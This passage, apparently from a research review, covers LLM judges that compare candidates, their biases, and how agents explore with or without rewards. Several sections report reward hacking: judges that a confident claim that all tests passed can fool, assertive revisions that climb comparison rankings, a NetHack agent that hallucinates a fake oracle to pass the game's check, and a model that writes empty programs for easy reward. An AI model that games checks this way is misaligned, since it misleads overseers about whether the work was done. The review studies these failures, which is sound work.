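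Newer and larger models lean less toward an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity (2026)* measures how often a judge picks the first answer and how far that rate is from 50%. Across 21 judges, the distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 5 points. This measure detects only a consistent lean, so a judge that changed its verdicts at random would also score well.

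Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the judge's preference for one position, but takes twice as many judgements. Suppose candidate A is one unit better than B on the Bradley-Terry scale, so an unbiased judge prefers it 73 per cent of the time. A biased judge adds two units to whichever candidate comes second, so it prefers A 27 per cent of the time when A comes first and 95 per cent when A comes second. The average is 61 per cent, which correctly ranks A above B. But a search that converts this average back into a gap in quality underestimates the gap, getting 0.45 units instead of 1.

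A search can instead discard contradictory verdicts, as Duel-Evolve does. A search that used GPT-5.2 to compare the long texts in the table would discard more than half of its comparisons.

Neither method can correct a bias towards something in the candidate itself, such as an assertive tone, because it is present in both positions. Tripathi and colleagues combined the verdicts from both orders, and tone still reversed 35 per cent of them.

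How much order effects matter also depends on which pairs the search compares. Brocai and Becker found that swapping the order changed verdicts mostly on pairs that people had rated as almost equal. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66 per cent of the closest quarter of school texts and 96 per cent of the most distant quarter. Mistakes on close pairs barely affect a ranking of 200 texts, so Gemma-3-4B's ranking agreed with the teachers' ratings almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69), even though Gemma changed most of its verdicts when the order was swapped.

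Judging errors matter more in a search that improves candidates step by step. A gate compares each child with its parent, and the two are often very similar, so many of its decisions involve the kind of pairs that judges compare least consistently. A few wrong decisions between near-equals do little harm, but a consistent bias towards longer or more confident candidates adds up over successive steps, as it would along a path in UPA's tree.

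### Favour for its own answers, and cycles

Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer 500 requests and then had each model compare all the answers, including its own. They checked how far each model's rating of itself differed from the other nine models' average rating of it. GLM-4-flash rated itself 90 per cent higher than the others did, while GPT-4o rated itself 38 per cent lower. The other judges could be wrong too, so these figures measure disagreement, not necessarily error.

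When one model writes every candidate in a search, a judge's bias towards its own style helps them all about equally. The bias matters more when several models write candidates, or when a revision can win by sounding more like the judge. Using a panel of different judges can cancel out their individual biases. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, without human labels, to move ten judges' ratings towards their consensus, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that if most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the consensus will keep it.

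Cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are a smaller problem. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older models judge answers from sets of three systems. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4 to 8 per cent of requests, most often when the three systems were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent.

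Judging the answers in both orders, rather than in one random order, reduced these inconsistencies by 17 to 44 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo. Some remained even on requests where the order had not changed any verdict. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, judging both orders slightly increased the inconsistencies. Its preferences depended mostly on the answers' positions, so averaging the two orders left its verdicts close to even, and small errors could decide which answer won. Having the judge reason first reduced the effect of order but produced more inconsistencies.

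More recent small judges did better in Brocai and Becker's tests. Six models judged two sets of texts and produced no full cycles in the groups of three that the researchers checked. Almost all the remaining inconsistencies had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", which is reasonable if the judge can't detect small differences.

The consistency of comparisons also depends on the number of requests. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the requests, they found no cycles among 20 systems. The same averaging helps a search for a prompt, but not an agent with a single task.

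### Judging whole trajectories

An agent's trajectory is harder to judge than a short answer, because it may contain a single wrong tool call among dozens of correct ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench to test how well models judge trajectories. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which agents used tools such as search or booking services. In each pair, both agents had the same request and tools, but one trajectory was better. In the worse one, the agent may invent tool results, ignore changes to the request or repeat calls that have already failed.

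The table shows some of the results. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Judge | Method | All categories | Hard planning over several user turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Compares | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Compares | 69.6% | 61.6% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, trained evaluator | Scores separately | 69.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | Compares | 68.5% | 45.8% |
| RRM-32B, trained evaluator | Compares | 66.5% | 62.1% |
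| QRM-Gemma-2-27B, trained evaluator | Scores separately | 52.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | Compares | 50.7% | 36.2% |

The best judge that compares trajectories and the best evaluator that scores them are less than one point apart. They are different models with different training, so this is weak evidence about whether comparing is more reliable than scoring. No general language model judged the same trajectories both ways. The last column covers only 73 pairs, too few to distinguish GPT-5's result there from guessing.

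A judgment counts as "right" here if it matches the choice of a panel of other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which picked the better trajectory in each pair. Two people then judged a sample of 291 pairs. They agreed well with each other, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often they agreed with the panel.

In the benchmark, how well comparison works on long trajectories depends on whether length is measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) or in turns. Judges that compare trajectories had fairly stable accuracy on short inputs, but several did worse than guessing when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. Evaluators that score one trajectory at a time declined more gradually as the number of tokens grew. When length was measured in turns, the judges that compare did better on long trajectories than the evaluators that score.

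| Turns in the trajectory | Judges that compare | Evaluators that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The collapse above 32,000 tokens is probably based on very few pairs. The longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000 tokens, and the category with the longest trajectories averages about 6,500, so an input gets that long only when a judge reads two unusually long trajectories together. The turn counts are therefore better evidence for typical tasks, but the token counts are a reason to shorten trajectories before comparing them.

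The judges' mistakes had patterns that an agent could exploit. When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that called one over an agent that answered directly. After an error, they tended to reward any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call.

Judges of this quality can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt each task in a tool-use benchmark four times and let different judges pick one attempt. The first attempts scored 48.7 per cent, Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1, and perfect choices would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus achieved half of the possible gain. Llama-3.2-8B's choices scored 49.4, about the same as picking at random.

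### Choosing among ten attempts at a computer task

Comparison worked better for computer-use agents when the records of their attempts were shorter. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had an agent attempt each OSWorld task ten times from the same starting state. For every action, a model described what had changed on screen, using screenshots from before and after and a close-up around the pointer. A judge then read the descriptions for all ten attempts, along with the first and last screenshot of each, and chose one attempt in a single list-wise comparison.

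| How the agent chose, with GPT-5 Mini | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No choice (average attempt) | 49.8% |
| Separate scores from 1 to 5 | 50.4% |
| Comparison of screenshots | 56.0% |
| Comparison of written accounts | 60.2% |

Selecting by separate scores added only about two solved tasks out of 361. Selecting by comparison added many more, even from screenshots alone, and including the written accounts added another four points. The separate scores came from an adapted version of an existing web judge with its own instructions, and those instructions may explain some of the difference.

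GPT-5 also improved, from 62.6 to 69.9 per cent. With five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 to choose from, the score reached 72.6 per cent, slightly above the published human result of 72.4. That score depended partly on true rewards, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues chose this pair of models after testing 11 combinations on the same benchmark. GPT-5 was also choosing between its own attempts and Opus's, although Opus wrote all the accounts, which probably hid most differences in style.

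On 159 tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, so the judge's choice among them mattered. According to the benchmark, the judge chose a successful attempt 78.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked the apparent mistakes by hand and decided that many of those attempts had succeeded, which raised the figure to 92.8 per cent. The check could only raise the figure, because they did not recheck the attempts that the benchmark had counted as successes.

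Some of the judge's remaining mistakes came from missed details, such as a minus sign. Others came from a bias toward visible activity. The judge sometimes ranked a failed attempt with a long record of clicks above a successful one that used a single short program, which left little to describe.

List-wise choice has a further weakness, because a model's preference between two candidates can depend on the others in the list. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one of three answers with another, Llama 3 models reversed their preference between the remaining two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. One unusual attempt could therefore change which of the others the model chooses.

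Choosing among ten attempts costs about 3 cents once the accounts exist, while each attempt costs 72 cents. The agent must also be able to repeat the task safely, which rules out sending an email or placing an order outside a test environment.

Later agents get similar results without choosing among attempts. *SCALECUA (2026)* raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 41.8 to 68.7 per cent on OSWorld by training it on tasks with automatic checks. That is close to GPT-5's score when a judge picks from ten attempts. The training used true rewards, so it can replace choosing among attempts only where someone can write the checks.

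### Searching harder against a biased judge

A search that tries more candidates also gives its judge more chances to overrate a wrong one. If the judge consistently misses some kind of error, this can outweigh the benefit of the extra candidates.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts are right and 48 per cent are wrong in ways that the judge detects. The other 2 per cent are wrong but contain something that the judge always ranks above right attempts, such as a confident statement that all tests passed. The judge makes no other mistakes. With *N* attempts, the judge picks a right one with probability 0.98ᴺ − 0.48ᴺ.

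| Attempts | Chance that the chosen one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

The judge is right about 98 per cent of attempts, yet the result gets worse as the number of attempts rises above five. If the search revised its candidates, the result would probably start to get worse sooner, because the misleading attempts would win and be used to produce later candidates. Those candidates would inherit the flaw, so it would no longer be rare.

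The computer-use experiment comes closest to measuring this. When the model scored each attempt separately, the share of tasks solved rose slightly up to about four attempts, levelled off, and then fell at around ten. The fall is small and could be chance, but the extra attempts clearly didn't help. When the model compared attempts with each other, the share was still rising at ten. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't show whether a search with hundreds of candidates would keep improving.

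Deliberate attempts to please a judge have a larger effect. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models by comparing their answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking, although the content of their answers had not improved. The same kind of change had a smaller effect when the ranking used separate scores. A search that keeps whichever revision wins a comparison could therefore make answers more assertive without improving them, even if nobody intended it.

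Singh and colleagues ran into related problems when they trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The model learned to give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but provided no useful feedback for writing programs. When both programs in a pair were wrong, the model could also earn rewards by writing empty programs, because those were easy to judge correctly. They fixed the first problem by rewarding only ratings close to the truth, and the second by training only on pairs with at least one correct program. Both fixes rely on tests that show which programs are correct.

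## Can an agent explore before it has a task or a reward?

An agent can learn how an environment works before it has a task, and this knowledge often helps once the task arrives. It can find out which button opens which page without knowing what the user wants, whereas a judge that compares two trajectories has to know that. Exploration can't supply the goal. In experiments with language-model agents, the goal has come from task rewards, expert demonstrations or a simulator's internal records.

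### Preparing for every possible reward

The older sense of "reward-free" in reinforcement learning refers to a precise version of this problem. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the agent acts in an unknown environment without seeing any rewards. In the second, it is given a reward function and must work out a good policy from the data it has already collected, without acting further.

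1. For each state and each step of an episode, pretend that being in that state at that step is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Have an ordinary learning algorithm find policies that get there.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection and record where each action leads.
3. Use the records to estimate the probability of every outcome of every action.
4. When a reward arrives, plan inside this estimated model.

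The agent can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, a reward there adds almost nothing to the average reward per episode.

With high probability, the agent's policy will earn on average at most ε less than the best possible policy. This guarantee holds for any reward and any number of rewards, even ones chosen to expose gaps in the data.

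With *S* states and *A* actions, the number of episodes grows in proportion to *S*²*A*/ε², multiplied by a power of the episode length *H*. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the *S*². The agent has to learn how likely each action is to lead from each state to each possible next state, and there are *S*²*A* of these probabilities for each step. If the agent knows the reward from the start, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to *S*, so in an environment of 1,000 states, preparing for every reward takes roughly 1,000 times as many episodes.

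Much of this exploration prepares the agent for rewards that no one will ever specify. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound for the case in which only *N* reward functions matter in the second phase. In that bound, the logarithm of *N*, which is about 7 for a thousand tasks, replaces the extra factor of *S*.

Even so, these results cover only environments whose states someone could list. A settings page with 20 on/off switches has more than a million states, and the square of that is more than a trillion. Every edit to a code base creates a state that the agent has probably never seen.

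*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces the list with *d* numerical features of each state and action, and sends the agent wherever its estimates are most uncertain. The number of episodes needed no longer depends on the number of states. But *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives that number as about *d*³*H*⁶/ε², and with 100 features and ten steps per episode, *d*³*H*⁶ is a trillion. The environment also has to behave linearly in the features, and there is no obvious way to find features of a website that meet this condition.

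### A bonus for interesting events

An agent that can't visit everything needs a way to value some discoveries over others. The simplest is to reward novelty. A common bonus is 1/√*n* for the *n*th visit to a state, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, note that novelty works well in small environments but fails in those too large to explore fully. For example, a web agent rewarded for novelty could keep opening product pages forever, since each one is new.

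Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a language model's sense of what matters, and their method is the origin of exploration bonuses based on a model's comparisons of game events. They used NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "You find a hidden door." Llama 2 read 500,000 pairs of screens' messages and chose the more promising one in each pair, or neither. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry quality *r* to the messages and turned it into a bonus:

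$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} r / N^3 & \text{if } r \text{ is at least the median} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so finding a second hidden door earns an eighth of the bonus for the first. A separate, much smaller network then learned to play by collecting these bonuses.

The cut-off at the median provides the zero point that comparisons lack, and its exact position hardly affected the agent's results. Dividing by the count mattered much more, because without it the agent looped endlessly, seeking armour and weapons it couldn't use.

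An agent trained only on the bonus achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, partly because the model favors events that usually lead to progress, such as a door opening. The agent therefore earns reward long before it reaches anything valuable. In two tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents with the bonus made real progress. Agents with the task reward alone, or with a standard novelty bonus added, never succeeded.

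The bonus also helped an agent cheat at a task that requires finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With the bonus and the task reward combined, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a certain monster, eat the corpse and hallucinate until another creature looked like the oracle, which the game's check accepted. Neither reward alone produced this behaviour. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle.

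Motif relies indirectly on a true reward, because the messages came from games played by agents trained for up to a billion steps to raise the game score. The usual prompt for Llama 2 also listed killing monsters, collecting gold and descending as good, although the bonus still worked fairly well without these hints.

Zheng and colleagues point out that collecting such varied messages often requires a reward that an agent can learn from, which is missing here. Their system labels the agent's own messages while it plays, and it matched Motif on several NetHack tasks with rare rewards. The system still adds the task reward to the bonus, and the model labels each event by whether it helps with the task.

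These agents needed billions of steps, far more than a language-model agent can take on a website. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) instead uses a language model's judgment, without training. The agent keeps an archive of the states it has found. The model picks the most promising state to return to, tries some actions from there, and decides whether each result is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. It judges how promising a state is partly by how likely the state is to lead to a solution, so this agent's exploration also depends on a task.

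### Counting what the agent has found

Coverage is easier to check than interest. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with a list of checkpoints for each environment: places to visit, objects to find and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. An agent's Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is the share of these checkpoints it reaches. A program checks this by matching text, without a judge.

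Researchers placed agents in three text-based simulations (household chores, science experiments and crafting) and gave them up to 100 steps and no task. Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned. To test how useful the summaries were, they gave each one to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted a task.

| Explorer | Checkpoints found | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
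|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Exploring poorly led to worse results than not exploring at all. Training on task rewards made the small models explore less. In one bedroom, a model trained on tasks stopped after looking around once. Claude Opus 4.5 explored well without special training, so this weakness may mostly affect small models.

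Ye and colleagues then trained the small models to explore. In each exploration round, a model made eight attempts in the same environment, and the training reinforced those with above-average coverage. The main version of the training mixed exploration attempts with ordinary attempts at tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three simulations:

| Training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring |
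|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The row for coverage is the most relevant to an agent without a task reward. Training on coverage alone doubled the success rate, although some of that gain may have come from learning which commands the simulation accepts. Adding coverage to task training raised the success rate by 5.6 points, and 3.3 of those points appeared even when the agent went straight to the task. The agent did better partly because it recovered from errors more often. In failed attempts, the model trained only on tasks repeated actions 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.9 per cent for the model trained on both.

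Good exploration notes helped an agent in a kitchen task that required it to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. With notes from thorough exploration, the agent walked to the fridge, cooled the mug and finished in seven steps. With notes from an explorer that had found nothing, it used all 100 steps and ended up repeating the correct command while standing too far from the fridge.

The coverage signal requires privileged information, even though it is not a task reward. The checkpoints come from the simulator's internal state, filtered for relevance, and in the household simulation they include the objects that matter for the tasks. A real website provides no such list. The mixed version also used task rewards in five of every six training attempts. Ye and colleagues report that they chose this ratio because it gave the best success rate on household tasks.

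### Learning from the consequences of other actions

An agent can also learn by predicting what its actions will do. This requires no list, because the agent can check each prediction against what happens in the environment. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert demonstrations. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens. On a flight-booking site, for example, it might enter an invalid date and see the error message.

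The model learns from these records in two ways. In the first, it learns to predict the result of each action, then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In the second, called self-reflection, it sees the results of both the expert's action and its own, and explains why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. In a shop, the explanation might be that a red shirt is the right colour but exceeds the budget.

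The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on four of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations only | With prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods improved on demonstrations alone for all three models and all eight benchmarks. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat ordinary training on the full set. But the gains on realistic websites were small, and the agent still failed more than 90% of the tasks.

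The observed results of actions seem to matter most, and the model apparently learned more from them than from being told that an action was worse than the expert's. When it explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success on WebShop fell from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the same data as plain comparisons, with the expert's action marked as better than the model's own. This reached 53.1 per cent, but only at the best checkpoint before training collapsed.

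Neither method receives a reward from the environment, but the demonstrations are labels because they show which actions lead to success. Self-reflection relies on the expert's choice always being the better one, but sometimes it isn't. When the model tried many alternatives at each step, some of them would also have led to success, which may be why self-reflection worked best with only two to four alternatives. Zhang and colleagues also added reinforcement learning with the true task reward on three benchmarks. After this training, models that had first learned from their own actions performed better than those that had only imitated experts.

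### Varied attempts at a known task

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) shows how to improve exploration for agents that have a task and receive a reward of 1 for completing it. Such an agent learns nothing from a task it never completes, and making its output more random rarely helps. On a phone, for example, a more random agent taps slightly different spots on the same button.

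The method has the model write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the output at a lower one, so that the plans vary but the taps remain accurate. In one task, the agent had to save a note as a .txt file, which meant opening a menu next to the file name. None of sixteen ordinary samples tapped the menu, but at least one of sixteen samples with strategies did.

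The reward also guides the strategies. After a failure, the model's prompt for a later attempt at the same task may include the failed strategy, with an instruction to criticise it and try something different. After a success, the prompt may include the strategy that worked. Removing the failed strategies hurt performance more than removing the successful ones.

On unseen phone tasks, the trained agent succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.9 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. On unseen tasks that required calling software tools, the rates were 66.6 and 49.3 per cent. In programming, the agent learned to solve training problems that the original model had not. The original model solved 69 per cent of them at least once in 2,048 attempts, while the trained agent solved 73 per cent with a single attempt each. A novelty bonus did worse than ordinary reinforcement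 learning in programming. It rewarded unfamiliar text, but two programs can look different and do the same thing.

An agent can generate varied strategies without a reward. Even before training, mixing sampling temperatures raised the share of programming problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. But an agent needs tests to find out which of the 16 programs works, and without them it would again have to rely on a judge.

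### Finding the rules and the goal

For language models, the closest counterpart to Jin and colleagues' two phases is AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The agent explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with no reward. It knows what kind of test will follow but not the details. In the test, it may have to reach a target arrangement, fill in a hidden part of the grid or notice when a rule changes.

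People did better than five models from 2025 in all three kinds of test. The comparison favours people, because the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. How they explored is more informative than the scores. People restarted every world at least once and then tended to repeat their earlier actions, as someone testing a hypothesis would. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds.

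Newer agents explore much better on a similar benchmark. In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions it takes, including exploratory ones, with the number that people need. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its theory of the game as a program, which the system's software checks against everything that has happened so far. The agent uses the program to search for a plan, then carries out the plan, stopping as soon as the game doesn't match a prediction.

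With Claude Fable 5, this approach scored 99.2 per cent on the 25 public games and used 57 per cent as many actions as people did. The same model scored 58.7 per cent in an ordinary coding tool. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) cautions that simple strategies can solve all 25 games without intelligent exploration, so winning them is weak evidence that an agent explores intelligently. The difference between the two scores is better evidence, because the model and the games were the same.

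Tests on the ten hardest games, with Claude Opus 4.8, suggest why the method works. The score fell from 72.9 to 58.8 per cent when the agent described the rules in prose instead of a program, and to 52.4 per cent when it did not stop after a failed prediction. In one game, an agent without this safeguard wrongly assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, continued for 42 actions after the first sign of its mistake, and ran out of energy.

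These agents can find the goal because the game signals when they complete a level. That signal is a true reward, even though nobody explains in advance what earns it. Most websites and documents give no such signal. The agent could still learn their rules by making predictions and checking them, and could use its program to search for a way to reach any state it can describe. But it would have to write that description from the user's request, and even a program that predicts every page correctly can't show whether the description matches what the user meant.

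## Does exploration stay as good without absolute scores?

Exploration doesn't seem to get worse when comparisons replace a judge's own absolute scores, but it can get worse when they replace the true reward. In one experiment on packing circles, a search that used the true reward to choose parent programs ended with clearly better programs than the same search without that reward. The evidence is limited because most studies report only the accuracy of the answer the search returns, which also depends on how that answer is selected.

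### Exploration quality and final accuracy

Exploration quality has three parts. Coverage is whether the search generates a good candidate. Variety is how much the candidates differ. Allocation is whether the search spends its effort on the branches that lead to good candidates.

Final accuracy depends on both how well a search explores and how well it selects its final answer. Suppose one search generates a right answer to 80 per cent of problems and returns it for three-quarters of those. Another generates a right answer to only 60 per cent but always returns it. Both score 60 per cent. Better final selection would improve only the first search's score, because the second already returns a right answer whenever it generates one.

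Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured how much more often agents generate a right answer than return one. Five DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents answered each of 2,450 medical questions. A majority vote was right 41.1 per cent of the time. When the agents also read each other's answers and could revise their own before a judge chose, accuracy was 42.2 per cent, but the process used more than twice as many tokens. For every method that began with several answers, the share of questions with at least one right first answer was 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the final accuracy. When the most common first answer was wrong and a rarer one was right, the discussion still ended with the common wrong answer 73 per cent of the time.

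Good final selection can also hide a poor set of candidates. On 11,241 questions, Ji and colleagues collected sets of 16 answers from another model, Mimo v2.5, with its reasoning mode on and off. A majority vote was right 61.8 per cent of the time with reasoning and 20.3 per cent without. When DeepSeek picked the answer instead, the results were 64.8 and 57.7 per cent. A reader who saw only the second pair of figures would think the two sets of answers were nearly as good as each other. (The prompts asked the model to consider a different option each time, which may have scattered the answers it gave without reasoning.)

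*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) reports the same effect in a real search. In each run, a model wrote 80 versions of the program that controls an agent. The search received each version's true score on all the practice tasks, its score on a random part of them, or no score. When tested on a separate set of tasks, the candidates written with partial scores were nearly as good as those written with full scores. The candidates written without scores stayed weak and hardly improved during the search.

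Luo and colleagues then added a more careful final selection, which repeatedly drops the weaker half of the candidates and tests the rest on more tasks. This substantially improved the result of the search without feedback, because it found the few strong candidates that the usual rule had missed. It added little to the search with full scores. The final results therefore understated how much the missing feedback had harmed the search. All the feedback in the experiment was ground truth, so it shows that a search needs some signal, but not whether comparisons would be enough.

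Diversity also needs its own measure. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the diversity of both the full set of candidates and the best 100. The second figure is more informative, because a set can look diverse just by containing many different bad candidates.

### When right answers are rare

A search needs guidance most on hard problems, where few of its candidates are right, but Ji and colleagues found their judge, DeepSeek, least reliable on these problems. They had it rank lists of anonymous answers, with their reasoning, for 15,336 questions and counted how often it placed a right answer above a wrong one. On the questions with the fewest right answers, it did so less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Its reliability rose steeply as the share of right answers grew, reaching the halfway point between chance and its ceiling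 when about 15 per cent of the generated answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the halfway point was 29 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 37 per cent for open ones.

The pattern remained when Ji and colleagues gave the judge lists that always contained two right answers and six wrong ones, so the oddness of a lone right answer among many wrong ones doesn't fully explain it. Apparently, when a model rarely gets a question right, its wrong answers are also hard to tell from right ones.

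The rankings were still useful for final selection. On 81,390 fixed sets of eight answers, a majority vote was right 63.8 per cent of the time, and combining the vote with the judge's ranking raised this to about 70.9 per cent. Taking the judge's first choice beat the vote by 6 points even where fewer than one answer in eight was right. The vote is a weak baseline in those cases, because it will almost never return such a rare answer, while a random pick sometimes will. The judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the vote where more than five answers in eight were right.

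These sets were fixed, so a bad ranking could lead to at most one wrong answer. In a search, a judge that ranks worse than chance on the hardest problems would also steer later iterations away from the few right candidates. Ji and colleagues did not run such a search, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Averages that favour the worse branch

Comparisons can misdirect a search even if the judge makes no systematic mistakes. UPA values each branch by averaging how well each new prompt in it did against its parent. This average can send the search to the wrong branch, and it is also a bad way to choose the final prompt. The example below is a calculation from UPA's update rule, not a result that Peng and colleagues report.

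Suppose the starting prompt has a quality of 0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Two of its children are A and B, and each has three children.

| Prompt | Quality | Chance of beating its parent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| A's three children | 2.2 each | 0.55 each |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B's three children | 1.5 each | 0.73 each |

Branch A averages 0.63 and branch B averages 0.70. Both have four visits, so their exploration terms are equal and the search chooses B, even though the worst prompt in A is better than the best prompt in B. Branch A scores lower because its first revision was so good that it left little to improve. Only the comparison between that revision and the starting prompt reflects how good the branch is overall, and its share of the average shrinks with every visit.

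In a real run, noise would sometimes hide the error. If each comparison used five questions with win-or-lose verdicts, B would have the higher average about 63 per cent of the time, and the two branches would tie about 12 per cent of the time.

The rule has some merit, because B's children gained one unit of quality over B, and another gain of that size would take the branch to 2.5, above anything in A. If B's revisions stop improving, each tie pulls its average down towards 0.5. The search would switch to A after two ties, given UPA's exploration constant and ignoring the other branches and the similarity penalty. The rule does lasting harm mainly when the prompts in B keep winning without getting better, for example because the judge is biased towards longer answers.

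True scores would favour A at once, but they don't reliably predict how well a branch will do later. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that design training algorithms for language models and keep three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent with the best descendant was not the one with the highest score. Among 50 pairs of parents whose scores or later results differed, the lower-scoring parent did better later in 26, about what chance would give. However, the search had already discarded the weaker candidates, and scores predict less among parents that are all fairly good.

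Peng and colleagues found that comparing every prompt with the same opponent was by far the most harmful change they made to the search, although it addresses the averaging problem. If that opponent were the starting prompt, branch A would average 0.90 and branch B 0.77, which is the right order.

| Change to UPA's search | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3% |
| No penalty for similar siblings | 68.8% |
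| One order of answers instead of both | 68.5% |
| Win-or-lose verdicts instead of degrees | 68.4% |
| No exploration term | 68.1% |
| Comparison with the starting prompt | 65.9% |

Most revisions easily beat the starting prompt, so their win rates bunch near the top. A prompt of quality 3 would beat it 95 per cent of the time and a prompt of quality 4 would beat it 98 per cent of the time, although the second would beat the first in 73 per cent of direct comparisons. With the values so close, the exploration term decides the direction of the search, which becomes almost breadth-first, developing every branch about equally. Some of the 3.4-point loss may instead come from the final selection, because UPA also uses the parent-child results to shortlist prompts for it, and this change removed those results.

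The other differences are at most 1.2 points, about one standard error of these averages. In mathematics, accuracy was slightly higher without the similarity penalty (52.8 against 52.1 per cent). UPA's careful final selection may also have made up for some of the damage to the search. A direct test of the search would measure the quality of all 100 new prompts under each condition.

Another possible remedy is to put all the branches on a common scale. UPA builds one after the search by adding up the gaps along each path, and LLaMA-Berry, the mathematics search by Zhang and colleagues, gives most weight to a ranking of all its solutions. UPA could also use its path sums during the search, but they are noisy. In the example, the best prompts in the two branches are 0.7 units apart, while each estimate would have a standard deviation of more than one unit. In a case like this, averaging favours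 the wrong branch, and path sums often don't show which branch is better.

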